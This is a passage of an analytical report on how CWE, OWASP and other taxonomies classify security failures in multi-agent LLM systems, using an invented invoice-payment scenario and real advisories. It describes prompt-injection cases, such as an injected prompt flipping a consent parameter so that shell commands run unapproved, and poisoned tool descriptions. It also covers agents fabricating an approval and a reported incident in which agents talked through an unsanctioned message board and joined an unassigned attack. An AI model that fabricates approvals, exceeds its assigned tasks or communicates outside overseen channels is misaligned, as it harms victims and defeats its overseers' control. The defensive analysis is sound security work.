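In NIST AI 100-2, only the spreading instruction and the poisoned tool description fit an obvious heading, which is indirect prompt injection. An ATLAS entry would depend on the thief's method, so two thefts that exploit the same mistake could have different entries. The last failure would fit neither list if the two companies' names were similar by chance. Microsoft's taxonomy has clearer headings for some variants: agent impersonation for the forged handoff, agent flow manipulation for a check that an attacker makes the orchestrator skip, and excessive agency for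 the bank credential.

The classifications differ most in precision in the first three rows. CWE distinguishes six mistakes that the agentic list groups under ASI07, and the LLM list has no heading for any of them. This is consistent with how OWASP divides its two lists, and it means that a firm that adds agents to an existing chatbot needs more than the LLM list.

The same dropped caveat can fall under different headings in the agentic list, depending on what happens to the claim afterwards. If an agent stores "finance approved the change" in its memory and uses it next month, ASI06 applies. If the claim passes through several automated steps, the failure looks like ASI08. If a clerk reads the polished handoff and approves the payment, ASI09 fits.

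OWASP's Misinformation heading fits better, since the checking agent's sentence is unsupported output that another agent finds believable. Loss of data provenance, in Microsoft's taxonomy, is also a close match. Another candidate is CWE-221, Information Loss or Omission, which covers products that fail to record security-relevant information properly and so cause a wrong decision. The words "not checked" are security-relevant, and their loss led to the payment. However, CWE-221 usually concerns logs and similar records, and it is too broad to give developers much guidance on handling a model's summaries.

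Misinformation is also the only heading outside CWE that clearly fits the confusion between Verhoeven Packing and Verhoeven Packaging.

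## How reported vulnerabilities have been classified

The invoice failures are invented, so their labels depend on how the definitions are interpreted. For real flaws, the people who publish a vulnerability record choose the label, and they often disagree about similar cases. In *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) studied these choices in 295 GitHub security advisories.

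### A hundred GitHub advisories

A GitHub advisory names the affected package and versions, the severity and the CWE entries for the flaw. It has no field for whether a language model is involved. Shifat and colleagues therefore searched the advisories published between January 2025 and January 2026 for words such as "llm", "openai", "langchain" and "mcp". The search returned 295 advisories covering 133 packages, and the team sorted the packages by reading their documentation.

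| Type of package | Packages | Advisories |
|---|---|---|
| Runs or coordinates language models as its main purpose | 84 | 226 |
| Often supports such systems but also works without them | 16 | 34 |
| Has little to do with language models | 33 | 35 |

About 12% of the results were false alarms. The search would also have missed any advisory on agent software that contained none of the search terms.

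The team drew 100 advisories at random from the first two groups. Two of the researchers independently assigned each one to one or more categories in OWASP's 2025 list for LLM applications. They measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the share of decisions on which they agreed and *p*ₑ the share on which they would have agreed by chance. Kappa was 0.76. A second measure, Gwet's AC1, was 0.95.

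The gap between kappa and AC1 probably arises because most categories do not apply to most advisories. Suppose two people each answer "yes" to 14% of the questions and agree on 94% of them. Kappa is calculated with an expected chance agreement of 76%, which gives a score of 0.75. AC1 is calculated with 24%, which gives 0.92. The agreement is good by either measure, but both researchers used a guideline written by their own team, and another team might define the categories differently.

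Supply Chain applied to 44 of the 100 advisories, Excessive Agency to 20 and Prompt Injection to 18. None fell under Misinformation, the heading that best fits several of the invoice failures. Shifat and colleagues suggest that such risks may go unreported. This is plausible because when an agent drops "not checked" from a summary, the package's maintainer has no obvious line of code to patch.

At least eight of the 100 advisories fit none of the ten categories on OWASP's list. The researchers made 136 category assignments. Thirty-seven advisories had two or more categories, and seven of those had three or more, so these 37 account for at least 81 assignments. That leaves at most 55 assignments for the other 63 advisories, which had no more than one each.

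The same 100 advisories carried 55 different CWE identifiers, and the full set of 295 carried 99. The most frequent in the full set were code injection (CWE-94, 24 times), command injection (CWE-77, 22 times) and CWE-502 (22 times), in which a program may run an attacker's code while rebuilding objects from untrusted stored data. Shifat and colleagues found no new kind of coding mistake specific to language models, but their method was unlikely to reveal one because people who file advisories choose from existing CWE entries.

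### What a pair of labels shows

Shifat and colleagues also counted how often each OWASP category appeared together with each CWE entry. A large count may only mean that both labels are common. If *a* of the 100 advisories have the category, *b* have the CWE entry, and the two are unrelated, about *a* × *b* / 100 should have both. The last column gives this expected count, calculated from the study's totals.

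| OWASP category | CWE entry | Advisories with both | Expected if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply Chain | CWE-78, operating system command injection | 9 | 4.0 |
| Excessive Agency | CWE-77, command injection | 8 | 2.2 |
| Supply Chain | CWE-77 | 5 | 4.8 |
| Excessive Agency | CWE-78 | 5 | 1.8 |
| Prompt Injection | CWE-77 | 5 | 2.0 |
| Data and Model Poisoning | CWE-502 | 4 | 0.6 |

The most common pair is CWE-78 with Supply Chain, which the researchers assigned to all nine advisories that cite CWE-78. It is less informative than the second most common pair, CWE-77 with Excessive Agency, because Supply Chain is so broad that it covers almost half the sample. Excessive Agency is rarer, yet it applies to eight of the eleven advisories that cite CWE-77. This makes sense, since command injection through a model requires that the model can reach a tool that runs commands. The counts are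 so small that classifying a few advisories differently would change the order of the pairs.

In one advisory in the study, an attacker's text influences the values that a model passes to a tool, the software does not check those values, and the tool forwards them to a component that executes commands. The CWE entry for command injection describes the last step, and the OWASP category Excessive Agency describes the model's access to the tool. The developer could fix how the values are handled or take the tool away from the model, but only the OWASP category suggests the second option.

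A pair of classifications cannot show that one problem caused the other, or that an attack has to pass through the model, since an ordinary web request may also reach the same faulty function. It also cannot show how many people are at risk, because each advisory counts once regardless of how many firms use the package.

### How often analysts use CWE-1427

Shifat and colleagues linked 18 advisories to prompt injection. At most three of these can have cited CWE-1427, the entry for prompt injection, because the study lists every pair that occurred at least four times and Prompt Injection with CWE-1427 is not among them. A search for CWE-1427 alone would therefore have missed most of the cases, even though the entry already existed when the study period began. Five of the advisories cited CWE-77, and four cited CWE-79, which covers scripts that run in a visitor's browser.

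GCVE lists 19 vulnerabilities under the prompt injection entry, in a version that includes records up to August 2026. Vuln.today, a site that collects CVE records, listed 17 in November. In the middle of the year, GCVE listed 948 under CWE-345, *Insufficient Verification of Data Authenticity*, about 50 times its total for prompt injection.

The ratio is weak evidence of which problem is more common in agents. CWE-345 is at least 16 years older than CWE-1427 and broad enough to cover an infusion system that accepted unsigned data and a version of Firefox that sent cookies to the wrong website. GCVE also combines records from different sources. The ten CWE-345 records it shows in full all come from GitHub, and two of them have no CVE number, while the nine shown in full under CWE-1427 are all CVE records.

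Four of those nine came from Salesforce, which published them on one day in November 2025. They cover two coding tools, each with one record for code injection and one for changes to configuration files. If Salesforce had published one record per tool, the total would have been 17 instead of 19. The descriptions add little to the label. One reads, in essence, that improper neutralisation of input for LLM prompting allows code injection, so other developers could not learn from it what to avoid.

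The shell tool in Amazon's Strands Agents Tools, a set of tools for agents, asks a person for consent before running operating system commands. An injected prompt could make the model set the `non_interactive` parameter to true, and the tool then ran the command without asking. Amazon classified this only as CWE-1427. More precisely, the consent check depended on a value the model could change, which is close to CWE-807, reliance on untrusted inputs in a security decision. A developer who read only Amazon's label might improve the prompt but still let the model change the parameter. According to Vuln.today, MoviePilot, a media program with an agent, had almost the same flaw in a parameter called `confirm_dangerous`.

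Analysts have also applied CWE-1427 to poisoned tool descriptions. OpenHuman, a desktop agent, copied tool descriptions from outside MCP servers into the model's context, but its injection detector screened only the user's messages. CWE-829, which covers functionality included from an untrusted source, would fit at least as well. In a second OpenHuman record, also classified as CWE-1427, the program asked for approval during a chat but treated its background agents' calls as already approved. An email with an injected instruction could therefore make one of those agents send messages from the victim's account. The classification again covers the injected instruction but not the approval rule that let it take effect.

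### A probable slip of one digit

The newest of Vuln.today's 17 records, CVE-2026-106020, does not seem to belong there. It concerns *search-order hijacking* in Johnson Controls' software for its EasyIO building equipment. An attacker who already has high privileges on the computer can make the program load the attacker's file ahead of the real one. The description mentions no language model.

CWE has an entry for that mistake, CWE-427 (Uncontrolled Search Path Element), which is CWE-1427 without the leading 1. Johnson Controls has used CWE-427 before, as *CVE-2026-21661* shows in NVD, the American government's vulnerability database. A typing error is therefore likely but unconfirmed. Johnson Controls' *Product Security Advisories* link this vulnerability's CVE number to EasyIO Neo without giving a weakness, and the error could equally have arisen at Vuln.today.

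If it is a slip, one wrong digit accounts for about 6% of Vuln.today's count, while the same slip would change GCVE's count for CWE-345 by about 0.1%. An analyst who wants to know whether prompt injection is increasing should therefore read each record under CWE-1427, and there are still few enough to make this practical.

Other fields contain contradictions. One Salesforce description lists versions before 3.3.0 as affected, but a field meant for automatic matching stops at 3.2.0. A scanner relying on that field would miss a vulnerable version. The record for Millie, a chatbot from 1millionbot, lists version 3.6.0 both as affected and as the version containing the fix.

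### Agent flaws under older labels

PraisonAI, a framework for building agents, had a flaw that closely resembles the false approval in the invoice system. Before a dangerous tool call, it can post a request for approval in a Discord channel. The flawed code took the first "yes" posted afterward as the answer, without checking whether the message replied to the request or whether its sender was allowed to approve anything. Anyone who could post in the channel could let the call run, even by answering someone else's question.

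The June 2026 advisory in GCVE cites CWE-345 and CWE-863 (incorrect authorization). CWE-863 fits better because the message was authentic and Discord had correctly identified the sender, but the code never checked the sender against a list of approvers. The advisory proposes adding such a list and an identifier that ties each answer to one request. PraisonAI's Slack and Telegram versions already tied answers to requests, but they also lacked a list of approvers. The person who reported the flaw tested it with simulated chat services and stopped at the approval, without running a tool.

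This vulnerability does not depend on a model making a mistake, and a programmer can fix it with ordinary code. But the advisory lists no CVE number, so a count of CVE records would miss the vulnerability. A search for CWE-1427 would also miss it.

OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can run commands on its user's computer, is a similar example. It checked commands against a list of permitted ones. PowerShell, the Windows command program, accepts encoded commands after a certain flag, which has several abbreviations. OpenClaw's check did not recognise all of them, so an authenticated user could run an encoded command that the list should have blocked. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-53836* (2026), a record kept by Luxembourg's incident response centre, classifies the weakness as CWE-184, Incomplete List of Disallowed Inputs. That label is precise, and would also apply to the same flaw in a program without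 a model.

### Which flaws receive a CVE number

Whether a leak is counted as a vulnerability depends largely on whether the vendor regards it as a flaw. In GitLab, a platform for software development, an attacker could use prompt injection to obtain the contents of a private issue. GitLab patched this, published it as CVE-2024-3303 in February 2025 and filed it under CWE-1427. ServiceNow said its agents were working as intended when they leaked a confidential ticket, and no CVE number is known for that leak. The two leaks could expose much the same information, but only GitLab's appears in the counts.

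The publication date also affected how the GitLab vulnerability was classified. GitLab reserved the CVE number in April 2024, seven months before MITRE published CWE-1427. If GitLab had published the record immediately, it would have had to choose another label, as analysts of earlier injection flaws did.

The threshold for issuing a number can be much lower. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, issued one for the Millie chatbot because users could get it to answer questions outside its intended subject, at the operator's expense. Many developers would call that a jailbreak or a limitation of the model. A total that counts both this problem and the Strands flaw, which let an attacker run commands on the host, combines very different degrees of harm.

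A flaw can receive a CVE number without the vendor's agreement. The security company Tenable issued the number for a flaw in Windsurf, a code editor with an AI assistant, that allowed a file's name to carry an instruction into the prompt. The record lists no fixed version. GitHub also publishes advisories for flaws that have no fix, and about a fifth of the advisories that Shifat and colleagues collected had none at the time.

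The invoice system would probably never appear in these databases, because it belongs to one firm and CVE records describe products that others can install or use. If the payment agent's framework failed to verify signatures, the framework's vendor could publish a record. If the firm's instructions let the orchestrator skip a check, there would be no product to name and no version for anyone else to upgrade. The records are therefore more likely to cover flaws in shared code than mistakes in how a firm connects its agents and divides authority among them.

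These records also provide little information about actual attacks. GCVE shows nine CVE records in full under CWE-1427. CISA noted a published demonstration for one of them, the Windsurf flaw, and no known exploitation for the other eight. None of the 17 records on Vuln.today appears in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. Attackers may have had little success with these products, or attacks may have gone unnoticed, because an injected instruction looks much like ordinary text in a log and a victim may never discover why an agent acted as it did.

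## Whether existing classifications cover agent-specific risks

Nearly all the invoice failures match some CWE number, but a match is a low standard. An entry covers a failure well only if it meets five conditions:

1. It names the failure, so that an analyst who knows what happened can find it.
2. It separates the failure from others that need a different fix.
3. It locates a mistake that some particular person could correct.
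4. It suggests a remedy.
5. Someone can test for the mistake, before and after the repair.

Most of the five conditions follow from MITRE's rules for labelling vulnerabilities and for base entries. CWE-347, on unverified signatures, meets all five. CWE-345 fails the second condition because it covers too many kinds of misplaced trust. CWE-1427 is weak on the fourth condition. D3FEND, MITRE's catalogue of defences, lists no technique against CWE-1427, though the page is marked as experimental.

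### Three positions on the gap

Defenders of the current CWE list point out that an agent is a program. A model's output does no harm until ordinary code carries out an action, so there is always some point in that code where a check could have stopped it, and CWE has many entries for missing checks. MITRE's AI view cites a talk by Jonathan Spring whose title states the premise, "AI Systems Are Software Systems". MITRE's reading of reported AI vulnerabilities also supports the argument, and the advisories that Shifat and colleagues studied support it more weakly. The argument is incomplete because the developer still has to know what to test at that point.

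Advocates of new entries can point to MITRE's AI Working Group, but Cisco describes the group as reviewing "real and perceived" gaps, so a proposal does not prove that a gap exists. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) does suggest a distinct class. It separates flaws that an attacker exploits through the model's own behaviour, such as its choice of a tool, from ordinary flaws in software built around models. The researchers collected 41 of the former and 75 of the latter and had 20 combinations of agent and model try to repair them. The flaws that depended on the model were consistently harder and more expensive to repair, which is a reason to describe them more precisely but doesn't show that their causes are new.

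A more radical view is that a list of mistakes is the wrong tool for some agent failures. Qu and colleagues do not discuss CWE, but their argument tends to support this view. They compare an agent to a compiler, which is correct if the program it produces does what the source code prescribes. They argue that without a similar definition of correctness for agents, developers patch one attack after another and can never tell whether the patches are complete. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) adds that accidents can arise from interactions even when every component works as designed, so checking each component cannot replace checking the system.

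Critics of the format correctly note that CWE cannot show that its list of weaknesses is complete, but it was never meant to. A developer can use an entry on signatures without knowing everything else that might go wrong. Qu and colleagues' definition is also incomplete, because their argument that it is sufficient considers only the ways an adversary could corrupt an agent.

### Agent teams that fail without an attacker

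Agents often fail with no adversary involved. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Cemri and colleagues studied seven popular frameworks on more than 200 tasks. Six experts labeled traces, which are logs of what the agents wrote and did, and refined a list of failure types by comparing their labels over several rounds. Their agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. The resulting taxonomy, MAST, has 14 failure modes in three groups: system design, misalignment between agents, and task verification.

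A language model then applied the taxonomy to a larger set of traces, 1,642 according to *The Ineliminable Anchor*. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) reports that the model's labels matched the experts' with 94% accuracy and a kappa of 0.77. Task verification accounts for roughly a fifth to a quarter of the failures found, but this share doesn't give the chance that a given run will fail.

Newer work shows the same pattern. *Ask Your Advisor*, which studies when an agent should consult a stronger model, classified failed runs using the same 14 failure modes. The most common errors were ignoring another agent's input and verifying incorrectly. Verification failures were common on SWE-bench, where agents repair real software.

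The failure modes also depend on how developers connect the agents. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) classifies failures among agents that each keep their own context. Its classification has no counterpart for three MAST modes, including repeating steps, because those modes apply only to agents that share a process. It also includes modes that MAST lacks, such as an agent's failure to discover what another agent can do.

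Each of the 14 modes describes a way a run went wrong. Whether it is also a security weakness depends on what the agents can access and who can influence them. The table applies five modes to the invoice system.

| MAST failure mode | When it concerns security | Closest CWE entry |
|---|---|---|
| Step repetition | An outsider's email can make the agents loop and run up the firm's bill | CWE-400, uncontrolled resource consumption |
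| Failure to ask for clarification | Two suppliers fit the name on an invoice, and the agent picks one to pay | CWE-1426, loosely |
| Ignored input from another agent | The payment agent overlooks a message withdrawing permission to pay | CWE-862, missing authorisation |
| No or incomplete verification | A payment leaves before anyone compares it with the order | CWE-841, unenforced order of steps |
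| Incorrect verification | The checking agent compares the account with another supplier's record | CWE-1426 |

All five would be nuisances in a system that drafts birthday greetings. But a firm that treats them only as quality problems may overlook how an outsider could profit from them.

### An approval that nobody gave

Suppose the transfer tool has a field for the approval. The payment agent's model fills it with "approved by finance", although nothing in its context mentions an approval. The bank then makes the payment, even though no thief or injected instruction was involved.

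An error can belong in a security list even without an attacker, because MITRE's definition of a weakness requires only that the condition could contribute to a vulnerability under certain circumstances. For example, a dishonest supplier who notices that unapproved changes sometimes go through can send more of them. The case for listing the error is weaker if the model falsely reports a refusal and Verhoeven goes unpaid. That is mainly a reliability fault unless an outsider can cause it.

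CWE-862 meets all five conditions in the case of the invented approval, which supports defenders of the current list. The tool moves money without an authorisation check, because a sentence written by the model is not a check. CWE-602 describes a similar mistake, in which a server relies on the user's own program to enforce the server's rules. The developer can make the tool look up the approval in finance's records. A tester can then call the tool with a false approval and see whether it pays. The result will be the same each time because the test doesn't involve a model.

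The fix leaves the model just as likely to make things up. The checking agent might later report falsely that half the boxes arrived damaged, and the firm might deduct half the price. No database records the condition of the boxes, so the firm can't check the report against one. CWE-1426, which covers unvalidated model output, describes this failure but gives developers little guidance on preventing it.

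The usual reply is that trusting an unchecked message is a design mistake, regardless of who wrote it or why. This is persuasive when acting on the message has serious consequences and someone could have checked it. For the boxes, the firm could require a photograph or a signed delivery note before any deduction. But if the firm applied this principle to every message, each agent would repeat the previous agent's work, and a separate checking agent would be useless. Someone has to decide which claims need evidence, and a weakness entry can only remind the developer to do so.

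Unconfirmed statements often contribute to failure. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) groups descriptions of what went wrong when teams of agents failed at cooperative puzzles. In 64 descriptions, an agent stated a wrong count without confirming it, and in 109 it moved without confirming the layout. These counts cover only failed runs, so they do not measure how often agents do this in successful ones.

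### The same input fails in 3 runs of 100

Now suppose the payment agent handles one particular email correctly in 97 runs of 100 and pays a wrong account in the other three. If the runs are independent, the chance of at least one failure in *n* runs is

P = 1 − 0.97ⁿ.

A tester who tries the email ten times has only a 26% chance of seeing the failure, and needs 99 runs for a 95% chance. A thief who sends the email 23 times has a better than even chance of success. To be 95% confident that a repair has brought the failure rate below one in a thousand, the tester needs about 3,000 runs without a failure, and has to start again if the vendor changes the model.

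CWE already includes flaws that cause failures in only some runs. CWE-362 covers race conditions, in which two parts of a program use the same data at once and the result depends on which gets there first. Such a flaw may appear once in a million runs and is still classified as a weakness. Critics of the format would object that a weakness is either present or absent, and that no line of code here is wrong in three runs and right in the rest, but race conditions show that a weakness can cause intermittent failures. The comparison is limited because correctly locking the data eliminates a race condition, while rewriting the agent's instructions may only reduce three failures to one.

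CWE-1434, MITRE's entry on model settings, already covers settings that produce an "unacceptably high" failure rate. The entry fits if the three failures come from a high temperature, which the developer can lower. If they persist under the best settings, the correctable mistake is in the code that lets a single output move money.

One possible repair is to run the model three times and take the majority. For this email, the chance that at least two of three runs fail is

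3 × 0.03² × 0.97 + 0.03³ ≈ 0.0026,

or about one in 380. But a thief who finds a wording that fails in 60 runs of 100 would do slightly better against the majority, at about 65%. Voting helps against occasional slips and does nothing against a text that usually works, for which the firm needs a check outside the model.

An entry could explain all this, but it could not specify an acceptable error rate. Three wrong answers in a hundred may be fine for sorting mail but are clearly too many for payments, so a label such as "unacceptably high" has meaning only after the firm has set a limit.

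### Each agent is acceptable but the chain is not

Suppose the firm tolerates errors in up to 5% of invoices and applies that limit to each of its three agents. Each makes an error in 3% of cases and passes. If the errors are independent and no agent catches another's, the share of invoices with at least one error is

1 − 0.97³ ≈ 8.7%.

The firm has accepted three good agents and built a process that breaks its own limit.

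A gap between duties can have the same effect even if no agent makes an error. The intake agent is instructed to copy the account number accurately, the checking agent to compare the amount with the order, and the payment agent to pay what the checking agent has approved. Each agent follows its instructions, but none of them compares the account number with the supplier's record.

The name of CWE-435, Improper Interaction Between Multiple Correctly-Behaving Entities, fits almost perfectly, and the entry is one of CWE's ten pillars. According to MITRE's comparison of the versions, version 5.0 changed its relations to other entries but not its name or description. An analyst who used CWE-435 would only tell the firm that its agents interact badly, which the firm already knows. The entry identifies the failure but meets none of the other conditions.

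Whoever assigned the three duties and set the 5% limit can correct both, although critics of the format see their position confirmed because the fault seems to belong to no component. The process needs one more step to make the missing comparison. To keep the whole chain within 5%, each of the three agents would have to err in no more than about 1.7% of cases. An entry for a protection that no component has been assigned would be narrower than CWE-435. A reviewer could test for this weakness by listing what must be true before a payment and asking which component establishes each item. Defenders of the format might file the fault under CWE-862 or CWE-841, which would be reasonable for a payment.

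There is some evidence that reviewers could recognise risky arrangements in advance. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting case in which agents worked in a fixed sequence. The later agents did not verify that the earlier ones had found substantial evidence, and the sequence ended with a confident probability. The paper suggests that a strict sequence with no opportunity to check earlier stages makes this kind of failure more likely, but it bases this on a small experiment. Another of its cases, in which agents settled on a midpoint, did not map cleanly to any single MAST mode.

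Even a precise entry might not reach the right person, because the firm deploying the agent, not a vendor, has usually made the mistake. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act has a similar limit. Since 11 September 2026, it has required manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities within 24 hours, but Constantin (2026) points out in *The hardest AI security problems* that it governs products, not how a firm deploys an agent. Constantin also reports advice from Steve Wilson, who co-led OWASP's 2026 LLM list and works for a security company, which includes using read-only tools, making requests under the user's own limited identity and enforcing policy at a point between the model and other systems. CWE-250 and CWE-862 already support most of this, so a firm can use existing entries to limit what a bad chain can do, even when they don't explain why the chain is bad.

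### An error in shared memory

In another variant, the agents share a memory. The checking agent confuses Verhoeven Packing with Verhoeven Packaging and stores the note "new account confirmed for Verhoeven". The intake agent reads it the following week and adds the account to a supplier summary. By the end of the month, the payment agent finds two notes that appear to agree, although both come from one mistake.

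OWASP's ASI06, on memory and context poisoning, explicitly covers this case. The closest CWE match is again CWE-501, if the memory mixes confirmed records with a model's conclusions. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* includes a failure mode called "Filing on unchecked corroboration", which seems to describe the last step well. The paper treats it as a sharper version of MAST's missing verification.

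Databases have always held wrong records and programs have always copied them, as defenders of the current list can point out. This explains why it helps to separate confirmed records from conclusions, but it is less useful for repairing the error afterwards. When a clerk deletes the checking agent's note, the summary survives, and the agents may use it to write the note again. The developer needs to link each stored text to those derived from it, so that deleting one also marks everything derived from it as doubtful.

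The case for a new entry is reasonable because the mistake occurs in a specific place (the code that writes to memory) and can be tested for. The tester plants a false note, lets the agents work, deletes the note and looks for payments that still depend on it. Conventional software has a similar, old problem, in which a cache keeps old data after the original has changed, so an advocate would have to explain how this mistake differs. Code can match a cached copy to its original, but an agent's summary may contain the error in new words. That difference affects the remedy, so it deserves at least a mention in an existing entry.

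### Messages outside the assigned channels

Checks on handoffs miss anything that agents communicate by other means. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking skills communicated through an unsanctioned message board, and many of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and about 700 took part in the attack. The agents reached milestones together that they could not have reached alone, and some joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks.

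METR's three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their account. The investigators also had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that METR describes as often unreliable. The general finding does not depend on exact counts.

Two older CWE entries cover part of this. CWE-653 covers improper isolation, and CWE-514 covers covert channels, which are paths that carry information in a way the designers did not intend. Defenders of the current list consider these entries sufficient because OpenAI meant to isolate the agents, the isolation failed, and engineers can repair it and test whether one agent can still pass data to another. However, both entries are broad classes, and CWE-653 is mainly about separating parts with different privileges. Agents doing the same kind of test may need to be kept apart even if their privileges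 are identical.

A supporter of new entries could reply that isolation explains only how the messages got through. OpenAI also had to deal with hundreds of agents dividing up work that nobody had assigned, which fits OWASP's ASI10, on rogue agents, but not CWE. One can answer that CWE has never covered intruders' motives. For Hugging Face, the agents were attackers, and the relevant weaknesses were whatever flaws they used. But the agents were part of OpenAI's own system, so the distinction between weakness and attacker is much less clear in its case.

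Critics' strongest case against the format is that an agent's tendency to join work it wasn't assigned comes from training and may appear only when it meets other agents, so no developer could point to it in a design document. Still, the firm that runs the agents can limit what they can access and watch for unexpected traffic without first settling what caused the tendency. CWE-653 helps with limiting access, and a more specific child entry on isolation between agents of equal privilege would help more.

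### What a submission on lost verification status would need

Of the invoice failures, the checking agent's omission of "not checked" has the weakest match in CWE. According to MITRE's *CWE Version 5.0 and Schema 8.0 Now Available!* (2026), the group behind CWE-1461, the new entry on chip simulations, had to supply examples, detection methods and mitigations. A submission on lost verification status would need these too.

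| Part | Possible content |
|---|---|
| Name | Loss of Verification Status During Transfer Between Components |
| Mistake | A component passes on a claim without preserving whether anyone checked it, and another component relies on the claim in a security decision |
| Level | Base, with a behaviour (failure to preserve), a resource (a message) and a property (verification status) |
| Agent example | A handoff in which "finance approved the change (not checked)" loses the last two words |
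| Conventional example | A login service passes on an email address but drops the flag that shows whether the user has confirmed it |
| Detection | Review the message format for a status field, then send the same claims marked as checked and unchecked through many handoffs and compare what the recipient does |
| Mitigation | Have ordinary code attach the status to the claim, and have the code behind the tool refuse to act on an unchecked one |
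| Observed cases | Records of real products with this mistake |

The conventional example shows that the mistake does not depend on language models. MITRE could therefore describe models as one common way to introduce it, and the entry would still apply after current agents are replaced.

Observed cases would be the hardest part to supply. The handoff experiments by Sun and colleagues used invented tasks. PraisonAI's approval flaw is real and looks similar, but it did not involve the loss of a verification status. Without a published vulnerability, a reviewer could fairly ask whether the mistake causes harm outside experiments.

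The reviewer would also ask whether existing entries make the proposal redundant. A fair test is to fix every weakness those entries identify and see whether the failure can still occur. Fixing CWE-501 and CWE-807 would stop the thief's invoice, but a trusted clerk's caveat could still be lost. Suppose the clerk writes that a delivery is "probably complete" and the checking agent drops "probably". If boxes are missing, the firm pays for them anyway, even though the note is in the correct field.

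The closest existing entry is CWE-223, Omission of Security-relevant Information, a child of the broad class CWE-221. It covers products that fail to record or display information important for determining whether an action is safe, and the word "probably" is such information. An analyst could use CWE-223 for both the clerk's note and the thief's claim. The developer would learn that information was missing from a record, but not that a component had removed it while rewriting the text, or that comparing checked and unchecked claims would reveal the problem.

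An entirely separate weakness would be largely redundant with existing entries, but a child of CWE-223 limited to transfers between components would still add a remedy and a test. MITRE might prefer a smaller change, such as a paragraph in the "Technical_Nuance" field, which version 5.0 introduced for finer distinctions within an entry. That paragraph could use such a transfer as an example and give most of the same advice, though a separate CWE number would also let analysts count the cases filed under it.
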